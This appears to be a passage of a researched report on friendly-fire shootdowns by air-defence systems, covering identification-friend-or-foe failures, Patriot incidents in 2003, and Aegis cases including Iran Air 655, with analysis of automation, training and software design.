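Only Iran had full access to the unit, the crew and the wreckage. The Canadian team found the reported misalignment consistent with the Tor's specifications but could not confirm its cause. If the crew cut the power to move the unit, it may have lost its orientation, and the operator would have had to realign it. The team also could not confirm whether the operator tried to call the centre. Iranian officials suggested that overload or jamming had blocked communications. The Canadians considered overload plausible but found no evidence of jamming.

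Blaming a careless operator and a misaligned radar is also convenient for Iran's commanders, who had placed units on high alert beside an international airport, left the airspace open and issued no warning to airlines. The Government of Canada found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but held that these decisions had created the conditions for the shootdown. Either better radar alignment or closing the airport for the night might have saved Flight 752.

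### How IFF fails

For an IFF exchange to work, the interrogator must send the right coded question, the aircraft's transponder must have power and current codes to answer it, and the interrogator must receive and decode the answer. If any of these steps fails, the crew on the ground gets no valid reply and cannot tell which step failed, or whether the aircraft is an enemy.

A pilot may not know that the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system has failed. The British inquiry into the Tornado lost in 2003, quoted by The Register, found that certain power failures in its IFF might not show in the cockpit, and that ground crews had checked only one IFF mode before take-off. IFF also failed on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy jet in 2024.

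Failure to reply to a friend-or-foe interrogation is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. With Ralston's likelihood ratio of 2.25 for no reply, and nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, an aircraft that doesn't reply is still friendly 80% of the time. Repeating the interrogation adds almost nothing if the transponder has lost power. If friendly drones in an area routinely fly with their transponders off, a missing reply is hardly evidence that a drone is hostile.

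When an aircraft gives no friendly reply, a fighter pilot can fly closer to identify it by sight. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this is the next step, and that a missing signal alone is "not a basis to engage". The Navy's 1991 training manual, however, told crews short of time to assume that an aircraft that didn't reply was hostile. Ships and missile batteries usually can't go and look, which helps explain the temptation to make that assumption.

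### Identities attached to the wrong track

Data links, which share tracks between units, can make up for a missing IFF reply by passing on another unit's friendly label. But if the receiving computer mismatches the tracks, it can put the label on the wrong aircraft.

Suppose a friendly fighter and an enemy aircraft are flying side by side, 2 km apart and 100 km from a battery. If the battery's alignment is wrong by one degree, the fighter's reported position shifts sideways by about 1.7 km. If the shift is towards the enemy aircraft, the reported position is only about 300 metres from it. A program that matches each report to the nearest track would then give the friendly label to the enemy aircraft and leave the fighter without one. The battery could miss the enemy aircraft and treat the fighter as a threat, even though the original identification was correct.

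Delay has a similar effect. A fighter flying at 250 metres a second moves 2.5 km in ten seconds, so a report that arrives ten seconds late may match a different aircraft. If the software allows for only small differences in position, it may instead treat the report as a new object. The crew then sees two tracks for one aircraft, perhaps with only one labelled friendly.

A tighter matching limit prevents some wrong matches but creates more duplicates. Accurate alignment and synchronised clocks reduce both problems. Comparing an aircraft's displayed position with its known true position also helps, and the Tor crew in Tehran could have made this check.

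### The *Hessen* and Tower 22

Drones are harder to identify because friendly and hostile ones often share airspace and nobody on board can answer a radio call. Two incidents in early 2024 seem to show opposite identification errors.

On 27 February the German frigate *Hessen*, newly arrived in the Red Sea to protect shipping from Houthi attacks, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone after asking nearby allies about it. Both missiles missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German military news site's account that the drone was flying without its transponder on. American and European officials then began to investigate.

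By that account, the crew did not rely only on the lack of an IFF signal. But asking allies helps only if they know about every friendly flight, and a drone missing from their information looks the same as an enemy drone. The suspicion was also reasonable because hostile drones were common in the area. Germany's defence minister confirmed that day that two had been shot down. Sprenger's account does not indicate that a classifier mislabelled the Reaper. More likely, nobody had told the ship about the flight, and a better radar or classifier would not necessarily have corrected that failure.

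A month earlier, on 28 January, a drone had hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two anonymous American officials who said that a US drone was returning to the base at about the same time. According to preliminary accounts, the defenders may have confused the two, and so did not try to shoot the attacker down.

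That explanation came only a day after the attack and may be wrong. The attacking drone was flying low, so the defenders may have failed to detect it. If they mistook it for the returning drone, they needed a reliable signal from their own aircraft or a fixed route and time for its return. If they never detected it, they needed sensors with a better view close to the ground.

If the drone that hit Tower 22 was mistaken for a friendly one, treating every drone that sends no friend-or-foe signal as hostile might have saved the soldiers there, but it would also endanger friendly drones like the one the *Hessen* fired at. Telling all nearby units where friendly drones are flying would reduce the risk of either mistake.

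### The American jets lost over Kuwait and near Hormuz

Two more friendly-fire incidents occurred during the 2026 war with Iran, but they provide little evidence about automated classifiers in missile batteries because the reported shooter in both cases was an aircraft.

All six crew members survived the loss of the three American F-15Es over Kuwait early on 2 March, local time. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean fighters as well as ground-based missiles. Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), the Journal's sources were three people familiar with initial reports, and the fighter reportedly fired three missiles. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces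 Magazine also thought the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind.

The evidence for the single fighter is still incomplete. In an interview broadcast on Iranian television on 17 June, men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American base had confused the Kuwaitis. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) describes the claim as uncorroborated, and the men had an obvious interest in taking credit. In December, *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. If an investigation found that a ground-based battery had fired, the battery's software and settings would become relevant.

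In the second incident, on 4 December, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, in the military's first public explanation, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Abraham reports that an American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it. Investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, according to a New York Times report cited in DeCamp (2026), *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*. CENTCOM's assessment is preliminary, and a full investigation is under way.

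A fighter's displays also rely on software, so a false track or a wrong label may have misled a pilot in either case. But neither military has published what the pilots saw, whether IFF was working or why the pilots fired, so counting these four jets as failures of automatic threat classification would be a guess.

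## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators have published much more about three friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Between 23 March and 2 April, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported in April 2003 that no Iraqi aircraft had flown during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the newspaper why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. In both shootdowns, the crews' screens showed a missile, and the crews did not think they were firing at an aircraft.

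### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the descent began at 23,000 feet and the missile hit the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery.

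*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, explains why the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria for such missiles were "very broad" and covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards the base. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

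The battery crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They got no reply to an IFF interrogation and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) places the interrogation after the missile label appeared. If that order is right, the same transponder failure may have helped to produce the label and then seemed to confirm it.

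The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches and not turned the equipment off. At the battery, the interrogator for Mode 4, the encrypted mode, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, the codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4, because an IFF without power could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

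The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them what other units were tracking. The board thought that with this information they would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

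Accounts differ on how long the crew had to find this out. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the Tornado was labelled a missile to when it was destroyed. The three minutes include the interceptor's flight, and Hawley may be counting only the last part of the decision. The difference matters because the board believed that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could have waited for part of a minute, though at some risk if the missile had been real, but they would have had little chance to wait if they had only ten seconds.

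Accounts also differ on whether the crew or the system launched the interceptor. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched it, which would mean they approved a wrong classification. This fits the report by Kahn and colleagues that people confirmed some of the 2003 engagements in semi-automatic mode. But CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* describes a system that fired unless an operator overrode it, and Hawley's account of the following weeks implies that batteries were already in automatic mode. In that case, the crew failed to override the wrong classification.

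American and British investigators explained the shootdown differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that CENTCOM blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, without negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including five about Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. It accepted that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but judged them too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled a missile.

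A reply in Mode 4 would have prevented the misclassification and the shot. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. A different route home might also have saved the aircraft. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, which the planners had written without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* instead repeats an early report that the aircraft had strayed from the zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

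### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, an American F-16 pilot detected a ground radar locked on to the jet and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. According to Fox News, CENTCOM said that the missile had damaged a Patriot radar and that there were no American casualties. The day before, a Patriot crew had shot down a Tornado that their system had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile.

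The pilot made the error that caused the damage. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. A radar lock is weak evidence for that, because Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of allied pilots who manoeuvred hard and made frantic radio calls to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. The pilot had no label to check, and if the radar had belonged to an Iraqi battery, there were perhaps only seconds before a launch.

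It is less clear how the Patriot software classified the F-16. Government Executive reports that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and that the radar mistook the jet for an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) agrees about the automatic mode but suggests that the software recognised the F-16 as friendly. That would explain why the battery didn't fire, although an unready launcher would also explain it. StrategyPage also says the crew were sheltering from Iraqi mortars. Robert Riggs, the television reporter travelling with the unit, told CBS News that there was a white flash and that everyone thought mortars had hit them, so the "mortar fire" may have been the F-16's missile.

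If the crew had left their consoles, nobody was there to break the radar lock when the pilot reacted to it. A reliable way for the pilot to learn that the radar was American would have prevented the attack whether or not the crew were at their posts, but better classification software would not have.

### The Navy F/A-18

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq, to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which describes CENTCOM's summary of its inquiry, a Patriot battery reported one of them to its battalion command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front line also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops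 it was defending, with each unit's report making the others more confident.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail from Army sources. Riggs had left the battery by then. The screens at Echo Battery, near the front, showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. Intelligence officers had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads in this area. The soldiers had seen many false missile tracks over the previous weeks, but this one looked more credible, and several batteries seemed to be tracking it.

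After the Tornado was lost, commanders had left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Hawley explained in 2017 that they wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it. The standby setting was therefore the last barrier to a shot. The tactical director at the command centre, who supervised the batteries, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant it as preparation and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. The system already had a target labelled as a ballistic missile and standing permission to fire, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

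In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have left the decision to fire with a person at the battery. The commanders had used a switch meant for managing launchers to prevent unintended firing, and the director had no separate command for getting ready without firing.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he could see the missiles. He turned, and they followed him. Navy officials told his father that the encounter was probably over within four seconds.

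The published accounts agree on the missile label but not on what the label was attached to, or on what the command centre ordered.

| | CENTCOM, as reported by The Washington Post | Riggs | Hawley in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system labelled a missile | The F/A-18 | The F/A-18 | A false track, later blamed on electromagnetic interference |
| What the centre ordered | A launch of two missiles | Launchers brought up to operate | Launchers brought to ready |
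| How the launch began | On the centre's order | An automated sequence | Automatically, against the director's intention |
| Why the interceptor hit the jet | It was the target | It was the target | The interceptor's own seeker looked for a missile and found the jet |

Hawley's own 2007 report says that the software misclassified the F/A-18, as CENTCOM does. His later version is plausible but unproven.

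False missile tracks had appeared at Patriot sites across the region, and the radar interference Postol proposed could have produced this one. Riggs's sources said the command centre's screen showed an unknown target as well as the missile. The unknown target could have been White's jet next to a false track, or equally the other F/A-18. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had no recording to settle the question.

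Whether the software mislabelled the jet or produced a false track affects what could have prevented the shot. Operators could open a display that showed whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. If the software had mislabelled the jet, its speed would probably have revealed the mistake, but a false track might have shown a missile's speed. Echo's interceptors launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the other F/A-18 change from an unknown target to a missile. They had more time, and despite orders to launch, their officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

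The batteries' agreement was weak evidence because they used the same kind of radar and software, so one flaw or source of interference could have misled them all. A report from a surveillance aircraft that had been following the two jets would have been more independent evidence.

A warning from elsewhere in the region might have made the crews more cautious. According to an Army briefing cited by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but units in Kuwait never heard about them. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that Patriot sites did not share such anomalies with each other. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down after the first shootdown. That would have saved White but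 left troops exposed to any ballistic missiles Iraq still had. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have been a less drastic precaution.

Investigators disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this recommendation unfair hindsight, and CENTCOM decided against any discipline. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that CENTCOM's inquiry also found violations of standard launch procedures, but the public summary does not list them.

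### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. One was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that the exercise results had never led to a robust fix. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, Mode 4 did poorly in exercises partly because so many radars interrogated the aircraft that their transponders became overloaded.

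The IFF finding fits the Tornado much better than the F/A-18. No published account attributes the loss of White's aircraft to its transponder, and if the missile track was false, there was no transponder at its position to reply.

The Board also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky. The communication links were inadequate, and the systems could not reliably match each other's tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was. But the units that fired on White were in contact, and this spread the error. More links help only if they give the battery new evidence.

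The remaining shortfall was that Patriot operated largely automatically. The Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, which would leave operators less time to use that control.

### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The laboratory gave the question to Hawley's team, who read the classified inquiries, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Hawley concluded that the errors began with decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

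Patriot's automatic mode came from a system built for nuclear war. Its designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully correct the fault or tell crews how to recognise it. It assumed that the crews would compensate for it.

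Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 made these problems easier to ignore. The first President Bush praised the system at the factory, and funding followed. The Army shortened training and put less experienced soldiers at the consoles, and units learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Training was largely what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", which rewarded crews for completing a procedure rather than for noticing that a track made no sense. The board thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

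Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recalls a senior technical investigator telling him years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq, though a general warning about automation would fit many accidents. But other evidence shows that the danger was known. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. In one later exercise, a Patriot unit with simulated missiles would have shot down a formation of four F-16s.

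The culture of trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to fire promptly at whatever the software identified as a threat, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. By April, crews in White's area had seen so many false tracks that some doubted real ones. One soldier told Riggs he had initially wondered whether the first Iraqi missile his unit shot down was real. The day after White's death, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they did not trust the system. Echo's crew had probably believed the track on 2 April because it looked more convincing than the earlier false ones and other units had confirmed it, not because they trusted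 everything on the screen.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attributes the shootdowns mainly to how the Army bought its software. In *Machine Failing* he argues that Raytheon followed a "waterfall" process, which runs from requirements through design and development to testing, and that soldiers had little say until the end. By then, changing the basic design was too expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

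The two explanations overlap, partly because Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who also criticises this way of developing systems. They differ on how much difference better crews could have made. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk substantially, because they had so little time and information to overrule the software. He sees training as a way to cope with a hazard that better development could have removed.

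He argues convincingly that Patriot lacked a setting between full automation and none. Commanders who wanted a second look had to improvise one with the launchers, and involving them earlier in the design might have produced such a setting. The fact that known classification errors persisted also supports his argument. However, he blames the poor IFF performance on Raytheon's technology, whereas the Board criticised the Mode 4 system as a whole. In the Tornado incident, the battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked and the fault was in the British aircraft. Changing Patriot's software process would not have fixed that aircraft's power supply or provided the battery's missing radios.

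The broad missile criteria were a problem of software acquisition if only Raytheon could change them, but a failure of planning and training if the Army could have adjusted them for Iraq before the invasion. The Ministry of Defence says only that they were programmed into the computer. The Army's 2003 information paper suggests a training problem. It says that soldiers knew very little about the data they loaded when setting up a battery or how those data affected the air battle, but it does not mention the missile criteria.

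The best evidence against Ding's pessimism about operators is that Alpha Battery's crew looked at the flight data and held fire, avoiding a second shootdown. But Alpha was farther from the apparent target and had time that Echo lacked. Better training would probably have helped most in cases like the Tornado, if the crew really had a minute. The F/A-18 case also called for a safer control design.

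### What the Army changed

Immediately after White's death, the Air Force took over the authority to fire. Patriot units fired no more missiles during the campaign, and Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles at them. Hawley points out that waiting for permission could often take longer than crews have to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists more lasting changes. Battalion command centres received satellite radios to exchange voice and data with the headquarters that identified targets and authorised engagements. New software improved how the system identified and classified objects and matched tracks between units.

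The Army also tried moving the firing decision from two people in a battery's van to a larger team at the battalion, modelled on the combat centre of an Aegis ship. Hawley's team observed the trial, which also included a major software update, in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required standard, and simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, dropped tracks and lost connections were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the existing training did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software, but those who requested its release mostly ignored these problems.

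By 2017 Hawley saw some real improvement. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot, and instructors used scenarios like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and most of the new material was simply added to an old curriculum. The Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews faced situations they had never practised.

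## Two Aegis shootdowns: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024

The Army modelled its Patriot trial on the combat centre of an Aegis ship, where more than a dozen people share the work of tracking and identifying aircraft. A team that size has more chances to catch a mistake than two soldiers in a van. But two Aegis cruisers have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. In 1988 USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, and in 2024 USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet and narrowly missed another. Both captains decided to fire, so Aegis's automatic mode did not cause either shootdown.

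### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes a crew with good reason to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iraq had mistakenly attacked an American warship, USS *Stark*, the year before, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

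On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The ship approached the gunboats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the battle. The table below combines the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony, so the times of spoken reports are approximate. Distances are in nautical miles.

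| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude on the tapes | Events on the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, just after take-off | The radar detects the airliner. An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crosses the coast |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The crew also question an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west, which answers and promises to stay away |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First warning to the airliner, on a military distress frequency |
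| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | First warning on the civilian distress frequency. The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14. One of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
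| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Operators report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | The captain turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship |

The captain, Will Rogers, had known of the approaching aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. The ship turned at full rudder at 30 knots to keep its working gun pointed at them, throwing books and loose equipment across the combat centre. When the officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

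The F-14 label came from a single IFF reading. The airliner was replying with code 6760 in Mode 3, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor saw a different reply, code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode, and the ship had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14s. The reply appeared on a separate IFF box that received replies from a set distance, which the operator had to keep resetting by hand to follow a moving aircraft. The tapes show that the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not reset the distance for almost 90 seconds, so the box was still set to receive replies from the airfield after the airliner had gone. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

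Several operators also remembered a Mode 3 code of 6675, which the airliner never sent. Fogarty attributed this to faulty memory, but both wrong codes might have come from the same aircraft at the airfield.

Flight 655 never answered the warnings. The pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control and, in Fogarty's view, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if the pilot had heard a warning to an "unknown aircraft" on a certain course and speed, he might not have realised it was meant for him. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. Four weeks earlier, a British Airways flight had followed another American warship's order to turn and nearly collided with a second airliner.

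The crew of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the same track better. Two of them thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims, and their captain decided it was no threat, partly because it would pass well clear of the *Sides* and showed no sign of a fighter's radar. He then turned his attention to the patrol aircraft. The published timeline shows no message telling the *Vincennes* of his judgement.

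### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis recorded Flight 655 accurately but never labelled it an airliner, contrary to the common account that it did and the crew overrode it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the investigation that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode 3 reply was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode and followed the same air routes.

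| | What Aegis recorded | Where the crew could see it | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing until the missiles hit | A number on individual consoles, but not on the large shared screens | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Consoles and large screens | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode 3 only, code 6760 | Consoles | Mode 2, code 1100, from the separate box |
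| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | The large screen showed the airway as a single line | Off the line that airliners usually followed |
| Identity | The labels that the crew entered | Large screens | "Unknown-assumed enemy", then F-14 |

Some of these errors reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Fogarty's data contradicted all three points. The figure of 7,800 feet was a real reading, but the aircraft only reached that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. At least some of the crew's memories of a low altitude probably date from after the shot.

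The senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the Middle East, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Crist's view fits the sequence of events best. Rogers had told headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, then held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, so he was still open to evidence that it was harmless. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

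### Why the crew reported a dive

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to fit the events they expect. The main reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was convinced that the track was an F-14 and worried that the gunboats were distracting the officers. He broke in on the internal voice circuit at every opening and was eventually shouting. According to Crist, the coordinator's own console would have shown the altitude rising.

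The theory explains why the crew believed the aircraft was diving, but it is less able to explain where that idea came from. Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator called out distances and others heard them as altitudes, or that he misread one for the other. The aircraft was at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away. Crew members who heard "eleven, ten, nine" as the distance in miles fell could easily have thought it was dropping from 11,000 feet to 9,000. The crew reported that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate this confusion would produce.

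*Machine Failing* describes another possible source, based on later research by a Navy captain, Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474 and then changed it to 4131, the number the *Sides* had entered. It then reused 4474 for an American aircraft coming in to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would then have received the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. *Machine Failing* argues that the software should at least have alerted operators to the change.

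The Department of Defense timeline partly supports this. At 06:52 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the crew later reported and well above the airliner's. But a single reading doesn't show whether the other aircraft was descending, and the timeline mentions only one operator who looked at it. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and so ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but this finding doesn't rule out a mix-up over 4474.

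### Why nobody corrected it

The correct altitude was available throughout. Until the airliner was 20 miles away, the ship's radio warnings gave altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, so someone was reading the climb off a console and broadcasting it. The officers who mattered most did not look at the altitude, and there is little sign that anyone read the correct figure in the last minute and rejected it.

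Rogers did not normally use his own console readout and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who sat beside him. The adviser had the altitude on his console, but he told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Crist thought that a quick glance at the console would have exposed the error, and sent the adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense later withdrew.

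The way Rogers had organised his officers also removed a check. He had moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat and also made him responsible for radio reports to headquarters. The officer who took over as air-warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying for the job and acted largely as a console operator. The medical team thought the petty officer had taken the lead partly because he considered this coordinator weak.

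Jeffrey Ding, who blamed the Patriot shootdowns on the way the Army bought software, traces this one to the design of Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built the system, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of it. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and by his account ended up screaming at his boss about it. Aegis was deployed without one, so operators had to calculate the trend themselves from readings taken at different times. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy spent only one meeting of a few hours reviewing the software requirements.

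Testing was unlikely to expose the weakness, because test crews had much less to work out than the crew of the *Vincennes* did. GAO reported three weeks after the shootdown, based on interviews completed before the incident, that Aegis crews could often guess when a test threat would come and from which direction.

The missing indicator made the mistake more likely but doesn't fully explain why nobody corrected it. An aircraft descending 1,000 feet per mile from 15 miles out would have been at about 6,000 feet when the missiles launched, but the consoles showed nearly 13,000. A single reading was enough to reveal that something was wrong, without any arithmetic. The more serious design problem was probably that the large screens, which the captain was watching for the gunboats, could not show altitude, so checking it meant looking away from them during a battle.

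Ding makes the same argument about Aegis as about Patriot, that operators tested it too late for anyone to fix the problems they found. That seems too strong, since Fogarty and Crowe both recommended after the shootdown that altitude information be put on the large screens. But a change in 1989 came too late for Flight 655, and Jaffe's account suggests that the Navy could have had something similar ten years earlier.

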